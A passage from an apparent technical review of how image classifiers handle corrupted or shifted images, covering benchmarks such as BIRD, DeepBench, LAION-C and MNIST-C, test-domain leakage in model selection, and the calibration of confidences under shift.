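| Training on all 15 corruptions | Benchmark | No | Training has already used them | The listed corruptions |
| BIRD | Benchmark, through the first network | No | Unclear | Other corruptions from the same families |
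| DeepBench | Description of the place of use, plus a fixed list | It builds a test, not a training method | No, it tests finished models | The corruptions selected for that place |

### BIRD

BIRD starts with a teacher network trained to withstand the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. A student network, which sees only clean pictures from a different dataset, then learns to minimise

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\bigl(1-\mathrm{CKA}(u,v)\bigr).$$

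The first term penalises wrong labels. In the second term, u and v are the teacher's and the student's features for the same pictures, and CKA (centered kernel alignment) is 1 when both networks arrange those pictures in the same way. If two pictures are close together in the teacher's features, they should also be close in the student's. The number α sets the balance between the terms.

Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested the students on clean pictures and on pictures with four corruptions that the teachers had not trained on: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. With teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and students on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across three network designs. That closed 32.6% of the gap to students trained directly on corrupted pictures, compared with 16.2% for the best competing method.

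These four corruptions are the extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich provided for validation, so BIRD swaps the official roles of the two sets. Each comes from a family the teacher trained on, and speckle noise closely resembles three of the teacher's training corruptions. The result is therefore weak evidence about robustness to new kinds of corruption. It is much better evidence for the main claim, that robustness can transfer from one network to another, because the students never trained on corrupted images.

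It is less clear whether Pogoncheff and Beyeler used the four test corruption types when selecting which layers to match. They chose layers partly by how well each layer's features predicted labels on corrupted pictures. They describe the corruptions only as ImageNet-C, a name they use for all 19 types, so the four test types may have been among them. Any effect is probably small, since nearby layers gave similar results.

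### DeepBench

DeepBench prompts GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, with a description of a setting and a list of 16 image changes, and has it select the changes that suit that setting. Koddenbrock and colleagues ran the prompt ten times for each of six domains, including driving, factory inspection and satellite images, and kept the changes selected in a majority of runs. GPT-4o selected clouds for satellite images and never selected rain for medical images.

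The selection reflects the place of use, but it is limited to the changes on the list. For tissue slides, GPT-4o could pick a general colour shift but not a change modelled on the dyes, because the list doesn't include one. A pathologist who wasn't limited to the list could do better.

Koddenbrock and colleagues prompt GPT-4o as an expert in data augmentation, ask it for augmentations, and use its answers as tests. The same list could therefore also be used for training, but a developer who used it for both would learn only how the model handles the changes GPT-4o had picked.

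DeepBench can also run without labels, which developers often lack for a new place of use. It then measures how often a corruption changes the model's answer:

$$\mathrm{FP}(x) = P_\theta\bigl(f(c(x,\theta)) \neq f(x)\bigr).$$

Here c is a corruption and θ its randomly drawn settings, such as its strength. A model that repeats the same wrong answer gets a perfect score of 0, so a low value could hide poor accuracy. In tests of three models that connect pictures with text, the measure did track accuracy closely, with correlations between −0.79 and −1.00 depending on the model and domain. But it also assumes that the corruption leaves the correct answer unchanged, and someone who knows the task has to supply that assumption.

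### Choosing a model with the test data

Researchers can keep a shift out of training and still use it to select a model. Suppose they train 20 versions of a network on clean pictures, test them all on fog and report the best score. None of the 20 has trained on fog, but the reported score is likely to be high partly because of luck, since it was chosen as the highest of 20.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing a version:

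- **Training domains.** Set aside some pictures from every training domain and choose the version that does best on them. This assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave one domain out.** Train without one of the training domains, test on it, and repeat for each of the others. Choose the settings with the best average and retrain on everything. This assumes that training and test domains come from a common population.
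- **Test domain.** Choose the version that does best on some pictures from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods under these rules. The table shows the accuracy of two of the methods, ERM and IRM. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training on the pictures from all training domains. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every domain. Colored MNIST is a two-class task with coloured digits, in which the relationship between picture and label depends on the domain.

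| Selection rule | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

Choosing models on the test domain instead of the training domains raised the average accuracy of the nine methods by about 2.3 points, but the gain was very uneven. For IRM on Colored MNIST it was 18.4 points, enough to raise accuracy from roughly chance to a respectable level.

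The selection rule also changed which method looked better. IRM trails ordinary training by 1.0 point under the first rule and leads by 0.3 under the last. The lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ordinary training averages 70.7% and IRM 69.0% with test-domain selection. A paper that selected IRM models on the test domain and ordinary training models on the training domains would have reported a 2.2-point lead for IRM across all seven datasets, most of it due to the selection rule.

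Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited the leakage by using a fifth of the test domain's pictures for selection and the rest for the final score, and by allowing only 20 looks per method. The 70.2% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a developer who has some labelled pictures from the new domain. It is too optimistic for a developer who has none, which is the case domain generalisation is about.

They recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to select a model. If researchers use the test domain, they should say so and limit access to it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the difference between test-domain and training-domain selection as a measure of possible leakage. It reports that testing on several domains at once reduces the difference, because settings that happen to suit one domain are less likely to suit them all.

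### Splitting the corruption types

Keeping separate pictures for selection doesn't help if they have the same corruptions as the test pictures. Mintun and colleagues therefore propose splitting the corruption types between selection and testing.

Corruption robustness can be viewed as a second learning task on top of classification, with the augmentations as its training set and the corruption types as its test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations. With so few examples, good practice would be to tune methods on one group of corruption types, used as a validation set, and keep a dissimilar group for the final test.

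Drawing the groups at random would usually fail. Suppose researchers pick five of the 15 types for validation. The three noise types avoid being split only if all of them fall on the same side, so the chance that related noises appear in both groups is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{12}{5} + \binom{12}{2}}{\binom{15}{5}} = 1 - \frac{792 + 66}{3003} \approx 0.71.$$

For the four blurs it is about 0.84. A method tuned on Gaussian noise would then often be tested on shot noise in the final test, so the split would achieve little.

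Keeping each family of corruptions on the same side of the split is better, but family names are an unreliable guide to similarity. Glass blur can act like noise, and pixelation overlaps with both noises and blurs. The split should instead follow a measure of similarity, such as the minimal sample distance or the overlapping score.

Keeping similar corruption types together leaves few independent ones, so a single odd corruption can dominate the result, as blue sample noise did for some methods on ImageNet-C̄. A larger set of corruptions would help. Like ImageNet-C̄, the test group could also become less independent as designers learn what works on it.

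### Exposure that nobody chose

Although designers can leave fog out of a list of augmentations, they can't easily keep it out of hundreds of millions of web images. Such collections already contain blur, compression artefacts and other distortions like those in ImageNet-C, as Li and colleagues found in LAION.

The score of a model trained on web pictures can come from exposure to the benchmark's kinds of corruption during training, so it doesn't support a claim about unfamiliar corruptions. This is true even though the model's designers did nothing dishonest. They would have collected the same pictures whatever the benchmark contained, and may have selected the model without looking at any corruption.

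Li and colleagues responded with LAION-C, a set of six artificial distortions meant to be rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs, which they grouped into 16 broad classes such as "bird" and "boat". They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares whole collections of pictures, to measure how far the features of the distorted pictures were from those of LAION pictures. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

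This is good evidence that LAION-C is less typical of web pictures, but weaker evidence that its distortions are new to the models. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established styles, so a huge web collection probably contains some. Mintun and colleagues found that a few similar training examples can be enough to improve a model's performance on a distortion, and a measure of distance between whole collections can miss so few images.

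Li and colleagues also point out that models find LAION-C harder. But they chose the distortions partly because models find them hard, and they set the highest strengths so that either people or one particular network could do no better than guess. A distortion can be hard because it is unfamiliar or because it removes most of the useful information.

To check that enough information remained, they fine-tuned a large network on photographs with the same six distortions. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, not from the test.

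| Distortion | What it does | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture and its colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a grid | 88.2% | 97.8% |
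| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers parts of the picture with patches of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distorted pictures remain recognisable. The experiment also suggests how large the effect of leakage can be. Training on the test distortions raised average accuracy by about 30 points, from 57.2% to 87.7%, even though no test photograph was in the training data. Accuracy on clean photographs fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%.

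The main result of LAION-C is more hopeful. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory. Without any training on the distortions, the best models matched or beat the best people. The models were far ahead on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard. Models and people were close on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead of models on distorted pictures in general.

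If the distortions really are unfamiliar, this result is strong evidence against the suspicion that large models only do well on corruptions they have already seen. The comparison calls for some caution, because it uses the best of 58 models for each distortion, and people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds. The models and the people also made different mistakes. Their error consistency ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical mistakes. Li and colleagues think the models probably use clues such as the background, which could disappear under some other shift.

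### CLIP without its most similar training pictures

A more direct test for exposure is to remove the suspect pictures and retrain. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They looked at ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

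About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch pictures have near duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of sketches with a duplicate in its training data, but 35% of those without a similar image there.

The researchers couldn't simply remove everything similar to the test, since any useful training picture is similar to it to some extent. They used ImageNet's training set as a yardstick. For a test picture tᵢ and a training set D, let

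$$s_i(D) = \max_{x \in D} s(t_i, x)$$

be the similarity of the closest training picture, where s compares two pictures in CLIP's features. For each test picture, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every LAION picture that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet picture. The remaining data was much larger than ImageNet but no closer to the test.

For ImageNet-Sketch, removing about 8.3 million of 201 million pictures lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%, a relative drop of 10.8%. On ImageNet-R, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%, a relative drop of just under 5%.

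By comparison, a network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's original advantage was therefore about 36 points, and removing the most similar pictures reduced it by only about 5. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that similarity is a factor but not the main one, and suggest that the size and diversity of the data help CLIP learn features that generalise better.

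Many drawings remained in the training data, however. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes very similar sketches of dogs but can leave sketches of cats. The researchers say they haven't measured how CLIP would perform without a whole domain in its training data, because it is hard to decide what counts as a sketch and whether a tattoo, for example, would qualify. The experiment makes near copies an unlikely explanation for most of CLIP's advantage, but exposure to drawings in general remains a possible one. Because the experiment concerns style, it also doesn't show how much training on blurred photographs improves a model's score on them.

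Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did the opposite and removed the training pictures least similar to six ImageNet-based tests. CLIP trained on the remaining 100 million did about as well as when trained on 200 million. The smaller set is useful for studying what CLIP learns from, but because they chose its pictures by their similarity to the test pictures, a model trained on it has an advantage on those six tests even if it has never seen any of their pictures.

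### Equal preparation for every model

Researchers who evaluate language models have a similar problem. *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes training on the test's questions from training on the kind of task in the test. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions because popular benchmarks use that format. This isn't cheating, but some models get more practice than others, so a higher score may reflect more practice rather than a better model.

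One remedy for unequal preparation is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. If one model scores 70% and another 60%, but both score 85% after the same fine-tuning, the original gap probably came from differences in how much they had been trained for the task. This method doesn't require knowing what was in either model's original training data, which is often impossible to find out.

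In robustness research, this remedy suits choosing between models for known conditions. A factory that expects dust on its cameras could fine-tune every candidate on dusty pictures and buy the one that does best on new dusty pictures. The factory would prepare its model for dust anyway, so the comparison matches how the model will be used. The remedy only works for models the factory can fine-tune, which excludes some commercial ones.

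Training every model on the same corruptions doesn't support a claim about unforeseen shifts, because the models have then already seen the corruptions they are tested on. If researchers fine-tuned every model on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, the comparison would be fair, but it would show which model learns those corruptions best. For this reason, Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, even though training every model on it would treat them all alike.

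## Whether accuracy gains carry over to other shifts

Researchers can test part of the linking assumption by training a network on some shifts and measuring its accuracy on others. The results of an early study of blur only partly support the most pessimistic view, that a network memorises the distortions in its training and learns nothing about others. People who hold this view often cite the study.

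In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took a VGG-16 network already trained on mostly sharp ImageNet photographs and trained it for three more passes through the training set, with some or all of the photographs artificially blurred. The table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct label is among the network's five most likely.

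| Further training | Sharp | Strong defocus | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp and four strengths of defocus | 90.6% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Strong defocus only | 16.1% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |

Training on defocus raised accuracy on camera shake by about 12 points, roughly 60% of the gain from training on camera shake itself. Vasiljevic and colleagues describe this as "a fair amount of generalization". But training on defocus slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion. They think this is because defocus removes fine detail equally in all directions, while horizontal motion removes it in only one.

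The last row shows the case closest to memorisation. A network trained only on strongly defocused photographs did well on those but could hardly recognise sharp ones. Mixing in sharp photographs prevented this with almost no loss of accuracy, so the failure seems to come more from narrow training than from blur itself.

*Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, 2018) gave better evidence that accuracy gains don't carry over to other shifts. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but did very poorly on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, although both make a picture look grainy.

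### Leaving one corruption out

A network might fail on a new corruption because it has trained on too few others. Mu and Gilmer (2019) tested this with handwritten digits in *MNIST-C*. For each of 31 corruptions, they trained a simple network on the other 30 and tested it on the one left out.

Training on 30 of the 31 corruptions raised average accuracy on the one left out from 90.4% to 91.7%. Training on all 31 raised it to 98.0%, so the first gain was about a sixth of the second.

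Mu and Gilmer give separate results for the 15 corruptions that they chose for their benchmark:

| Corruption tested | No corruptions in training | The other 30 in training | All 31 in training | Change from the other 30 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.3% | 87.4% | 96.9% | +31.1 |
| Canny edges | 67.2% | 74.0% | 95.7% | +6.8 |
| Fog | 91.7% | 96.6% | 96.4% | +4.9 |
| Zigzag | 91.8% | 96.1% | 97.9% | +4.3 |
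| Glass blur | 94.0% | 96.1% | 96.6% | +2.1 |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 94.7% | 97.6% | +1.0 |
| Dotted line | 98.1% | 98.8% | 98.8% | +0.7 |
| Rotation | 93.7% | 94.3% | 97.4% | +0.6 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 95.8% | 97.6% | +0.6 |
| Spatter | 97.8% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 0.0 |
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1% | 97.9% | −0.2 |
| Shear | 97.7% | 96.9% | 98.2% | −0.8 |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 95.0% | 97.8% | −2.3 |
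| Scale | 96.0% | 85.4% | 97.5% | −10.6 |
| Stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 98.2% | −16.1 |

The mean gain over these 15 corruptions is about 1.5 points, but it is positive only because of translation. Training on the other 14 lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points.

The pattern is hard to explain by sorting the corruptions into families. Translation and scale are both geometric changes, and the training for each test included the other, along with rotation and shear. Yet accuracy rose by 31 points on translated digits and fell by almost 11 on rescaled ones. Translation had far more room to improve, but that doesn't explain why accuracy on rescaled digits fell.

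The stripe corruption inverts the brightness of a vertical band through the middle of the picture. The other 30 corruptions include one that inverts the whole picture, so stripe looked like a good candidate for transfer. One guess is that the network learned to treat inversion as something that happens to an entire digit.

These results come from one simple network and small black-and-white images of digits, and changes of a point or less may mean little. Still, they count against the idea that a long enough list of corruptions will produce robustness to everything else. A safety engineer would also worry about the 16-point loss, because accuracy on clean digits hardly changed (99.2% before, 99.1% after), so testing on clean digits would not have revealed it.

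Mu and Gilmer found larger losses in networks trained to resist small worst-case changes to pixels. Three such networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors on MNIST-C as the ordinary network. On brightened digits, their accuracy was between 10% and 45%, compared with 97% for the ordinary network. Earlier work had found that one of these networks resisted small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white, whichever was closer. This works on digits whose pixels are already nearly all black or white, but it presumably fails when the whole image gets brighter.

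### Training on noise

The best-known evidence against pure memorisation also concerns noise. *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions* (Rusak, Schott et al., 2020) reported that augmenting training images with Gaussian noise of a well-tuned strength improved accuracy on ImageNet-C's other corruptions as well as its noise corruptions.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* provides a partial check by reporting the ImageNet-C results of a ResNet-50 trained with speckle noise separately for each corruption. The mean corruption error fell from 76.7% to 68.3%, and about 72% of that improvement came from the three noise corruptions, where errors fell by 28 to 35 points each. The error fell by 8 points on JPEG compression, 5 on pixelation and 1 on motion blur, but did not fall on zoom blur, fog or brightness.

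The gain from training on speckle noise therefore carries over to other noises, including impulse noise, which is close to the salt-and-pepper noise in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment. The failure they found doesn't always occur. But the gain is concentrated on corruptions that damage fine texture, as noise does. Rusak and colleagues tuned the strength of their noise, so their networks may have gained more broadly than this one.

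Laugros, Caplier and Ospici had measured the overlap between corruptions by training on one and testing on another. Their second 2021 paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, applies the same score to a larger set of 40 corruptions and sorts them into six groups by their patterns of overlap. Five of the groups are easy to interpret as spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, while the sixth is a mixture.

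They then checked the groups with 21 published networks, most of which they had not used to form the groups. For every pair of corruptions, they asked whether the networks that lost least accuracy on one also lost least on the other. The average correlation was 0.67 for pairs in the same group and 0.10 for pairs in different groups. A network's accuracy loss on one kind of blur therefore helps a good deal in predicting its loss on another, but hardly helps in predicting its loss on a change of colour.

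### The flat-minima account

Similarity may not be the only reason that augmentation helps. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that it works by changing where training ends up. Training adjusts a network's parameters until the loss, a measure of its errors, is low. The network is at a sharp minimum if small changes to the parameters would then raise the loss a lot, and at a flat one if they would barely affect it. A 2024 theory paper, *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, also concludes that sharpness harms generalisation to shifted data.

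The argument runs as follows:

1. A small change to the parameters alters the network's output for a picture, and some small change to the picture would alter the output in the same way.
2. Suppose an augmentation can produce every small change to a picture, up to some radius γ. A network that does well on all the augmented pictures then has low loss throughout that neighbourhood.
3. By step 1, its loss is also low for nearby values of the parameters, so the minimum is flat.
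4. A flat minimum gives a better guarantee on shifted data.

The guarantee has the form

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathcal{T}} < \hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{T}) + R(\gamma).$$

The left side is the error on the shifted data, and the first term on the right is the error on the augmented training images. Augmentation helps through R(γ), which shrinks as the radius grows. Div measures how much the original training distribution differs from the shifted one, and no augmentation can reduce it.

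If a shift is so dissimilar that its pictures could never have occurred in the original training distribution, half of the Div term equals 1. The bound on the error rate is then at least 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The theory therefore gives a reason why augmentation might help in general, but not a way to identify which unfamiliar shifts a network will handle.

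Yoo and Yoon also make a prediction that doesn't depend on the bound. Augmentations that often produce pictures close to the original should improve robustness to many shifts, and those that never do should not. This prediction held up well on CIFAR-10-C, where the three methods that produced some near-original pictures lowered the error by 11 to 20 points and the two that produced almost none brought no real improvement. On a version of the test with dissimilar corruptions, the same three methods also lowered the error, while the other two raised it.

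The prediction holds less well on larger pictures. In the table, "near" means within a fixed distance of the original ImageNet picture, and the other columns show percentage-point changes from ordinary training. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and OfficeHome contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles. In both, the test style is left out of training.

| Augmentation | Augmented pictures near the original | Error, ImageNet-C | Accuracy, PACS | Accuracy, OfficeHome |
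|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 3.2% | −0.03 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| DeepAugment | 3.1% | −12.7 | −15.4 | −23.5 |
| PixMix | 1.7% | −7.9 | −0.3 | −4.5 |
| RandAugment | 1.0% | −2.5 | +3.6 | −0.8 |
| StyleAug | 0.1% | +6.2 | +3.9 | −3.7 |

AugMix and DeepAugment produce near-original pictures equally often, but their results are very different. StyleAug produces the fewest and has the largest gain on PACS. The similarity between augmentation and test explains that gain more easily, since StyleAug randomises the style of a picture and PACS tests new styles. Yoo and Yoon found no gain from AugMix on ImageNet-C, which is odd because both Hendrycks and colleagues and Mintun and colleagues measured a large one. The difference may reflect how Yoo and Yoon trained their network.

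The theory assumes that an augmentation covers every small change in every direction, but the measurement records only how far the augmented pictures are from the original. Small rotations, for example, stay close to the original but vary it in only one way.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, because they can change flatness without changing the images. One of the training methods they compare is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which optimises directly for flat minima. SAM raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 39.8%. If flatness were the main reason that augmentation helps, SAM should have raised accuracy much more, unless the minima it found were not very flat.

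Yang and colleagues' own methods did better. They found that a network's first few layers respond most consistently to corrupted images early in training, then gradually become less consistent. Freezing those layers early raised accuracy to 42.5%. Resetting them to an earlier state and then training them slowly raised it to 43.1%. The training used no special augmentation, so resemblance to the test corruptions can't explain these gains. The loss was also flatter in networks that kept their early layers, which fits the flat-minima account better than the result for SAM does.

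So some robustness comes from sources other than similarity, though the gain is less than half of what Mintun and colleagues measured for AugMix on the same type of network. This gain may not carry over fully either. On MobileNetV2, a small network tested on 100 ImageNet classes, freezing the first layers lowered the mean corruption error by 3.0 points on the original corruptions but by only 0.5 on the dissimilar set. A gain can apparently shrink on new corruptions even when nothing in the training resembled the old ones. This weakens the case that overlap explains every such loss, although choosing settings that happened to suit ImageNet-C could have the same effect.

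### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

All the tests discussed so far, except PACS and OfficeHome, use images altered by software. Two papers from 2020 examine whether gains on such images carry over to unaltered ones, and their conclusions seem incompatible.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Like the relative mCE, their measure is meant to separate robustness from general accuracy.

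They fitted a curve β to 78 networks with no special robustness training. The curve gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a network with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a network achieves beyond that:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. If ordinary networks with 76% standard accuracy usually get 64% on the shifted pictures, one that gets 66% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

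Taori and colleagues' main natural shift was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Among ordinary networks, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and for worst-case pixel changes the correlation was −0.05. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness often transfers little or not at all from artificial to natural shifts.

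Positive effective robustness isn't always useful. Networks trained against worst-case pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. But this training lowered their accuracy so much that ResNet-50s trained this way were still 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ResNet-50s trained without it.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* instead compares versions of the same network on several new tests and finds that some gains carry over. In the table, lower errors and higher scores are better.

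| Test | Ordinary training | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R), error | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Naturally blurred photographs, error | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Shopfronts in France after training on North American ones, error | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% |
| Clothes at new sizes, angles and levels of zoom, score | 55.1 | 57.3 | 56.3 |

DeepAugment and AugMix clearly lowered the error on renditions and blurred photographs, and combining them lowered it further, to 53.2% and 51.7% respectively. On artificial blur, the combination lowered the error by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, and only about a third of that gain carried over to real blur. Neither method helped much with the French shopfronts, where the buildings look different. The small improvements on clothes mostly matched improvements on familiar pictures.

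The two papers disagree more about what to conclude from the data than about the data itself. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix gives an error of 8.0% on ordinary photographs of the ImageNet-R classes, compared with 7.9% for ordinary training, so higher standard accuracy can't explain the combination's 10.7-point gain on renditions. Taori and colleagues later applied their own measure, effective robustness, to ImageNet-R and found 11.2 points for the combination, which they called substantial.

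The same augmentations may help on ImageNet-R but do little on ImageNetV2 because only the ImageNet-R shift resembles the distortions they introduce. AugMix and DeepAugment distort texture and fine detail, and a painting or a plush toy also lacks the natural texture of the real object. ImageNetV2 photographs have ordinary textures and differ from the originals in subtler ways. *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites an estimate that much of the accuracy lost on them comes from statistical bias in how researchers selected the pictures. Correcting for this bias reduces the drop to about 3.6 points, which leaves little for augmentation to fix.

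This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. Laugros and colleagues' second paper offers some independent support. They built small benchmarks of six artificial corruptions and measured how well networks' losses on them predicted losses on five natural test sets. The average correlation was 0.67 when the six corruptions came from two groups and 0.72 when they came from all six groups. The improvement is small, but it fits the idea that a wider range of corruptions is more likely to include something that resembles a given natural shift.

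Laugros and colleagues also found that accuracy losses on ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P had correlations of about 0.9 with losses on ImageNetV2, but only about 0.5 with losses on ImageNet-R. Similarity of texture would suggest the opposite order. The likely reason is that they used the raw drop in accuracy, and more accurate networks tend to lose less on both ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues' measure removes this effect. Laugros and colleagues say their networks had comparable standard accuracy, but the set ranges from ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 trained on extra data.

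### Larger training sets

Taori and colleagues found only one method that helped on several natural shifts, which was training on larger and more varied data. On ImageNetV2, this added at most about 2 points of effective robustness, and one network trained on 300 million images gained none. On ImageNet-R, extra data added as much as 29 points.

Exposure to art during training may account for much of that larger figure. A network first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures had an ImageNet-R error of 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same architecture trained without them. But people post a lot of art on Instagram, while the makers of ImageNet deliberately excluded it. *The Many Faces of Robustness* acknowledges that renditions may not be a shift for this network. Pretraining on a version of ImageNet with ten times as many labelled photographs lowered a ResNet-50's error only from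 63.9% to 62.8%.

Most of the networks in these experiments are old, and the newer work by Yang and colleagues still uses conventional designs such as ResNet-50. Large models trained on web images appear to do much better, since the best matched or beat people on LAION-C in 2025 without training on its distortions. Repeating the MNIST-C experiment on such a model would require removing one kind of corruption from its training images and retraining it.

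## Whether calibrated uncertainty carries over to other shifts

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether a network's confidence falls along with its accuracy under a shift. They trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, then tested them on images with 16 types of corruption at five strengths. As the corruption grew stronger, accuracy fell and calibration got worse.

### Temperature scaling

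The obvious repair is to adjust the confidences after training. A network computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by a single number T, the temperature:

$$\hat{Q} = \max_c \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Here Q̂ is the adjusted confidence. Researchers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled validation pictures. If the scores for three classes are 3, 1 and 0, the confidence is 84% when T is 1 and 63% when T is 2. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's labels and accuracy don't change.

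Ovadia and colleagues chose the temperature T on clean pictures. The ECE was low under mild corruption but rose considerably as corruption grew stronger. A temperature chosen this way corrects the network's overconfidence on clean pictures, but if fog lowers accuracy much more than it lowers the raw confidence, the same T will be too small for foggy pictures.

Temperature scaling was still much better than no adjustment. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points, did even better under strong corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help, so the ensemble's greater size alone doesn't explain its advantage.

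Good calibration on clean data is also a poor guide to which method will do best under shift. Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on rotated and shifted MNIST digits by their Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Nearly every other method beat temperature scaling under shift. Variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each of the network's parameters, did best by a wide margin under strong shift, although it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits.

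### Tuning on noisy pictures

If T is wrong because the validation pictures are clean, researchers can corrupt the pictures before choosing T. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, did this with Gaussian noise at ten strengths. They chose the strengths for each network so that its accuracy fell in equal steps from its normal level to chance.

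They then tested the adjusted confidences on 28 other kinds of change. They used nine geometric changes, including rotation, shear and zoom, for the CIFAR-10 networks and 19 corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection for the ImageNet networks. The table gives the average ECE over four CIFAR-10 networks and seven ImageNet networks. Isotonic regression is a more flexible adjustment than temperature scaling, because it fits a rising series of steps from raw confidence to observed accuracy.

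| Adjustment | Tuned on | ECE, CIFAR-10 networks | ECE, ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.223 | 0.113 |
| Temperature scaling | Clean pictures | 0.159 | 0.075 |
| Temperature scaling | Noisy pictures | 0.095 | 0.062 |
| Isotonic regression | Clean pictures | 0.175 | 0.139 |
| Isotonic regression | Noisy pictures | 0.077 | 0.049 |

The CIFAR-10 result is more informative than the ImageNet one, because a noisy picture doesn't look like a rotated or sheared one. When Tomani and colleagues chose T on noisy pictures, the ECE for VGG19, an older network design, fell from 0.158 to 0.053. The ImageNet corruptions include shot, impulse and speckle noise, so some of that test was close to the tuning data.

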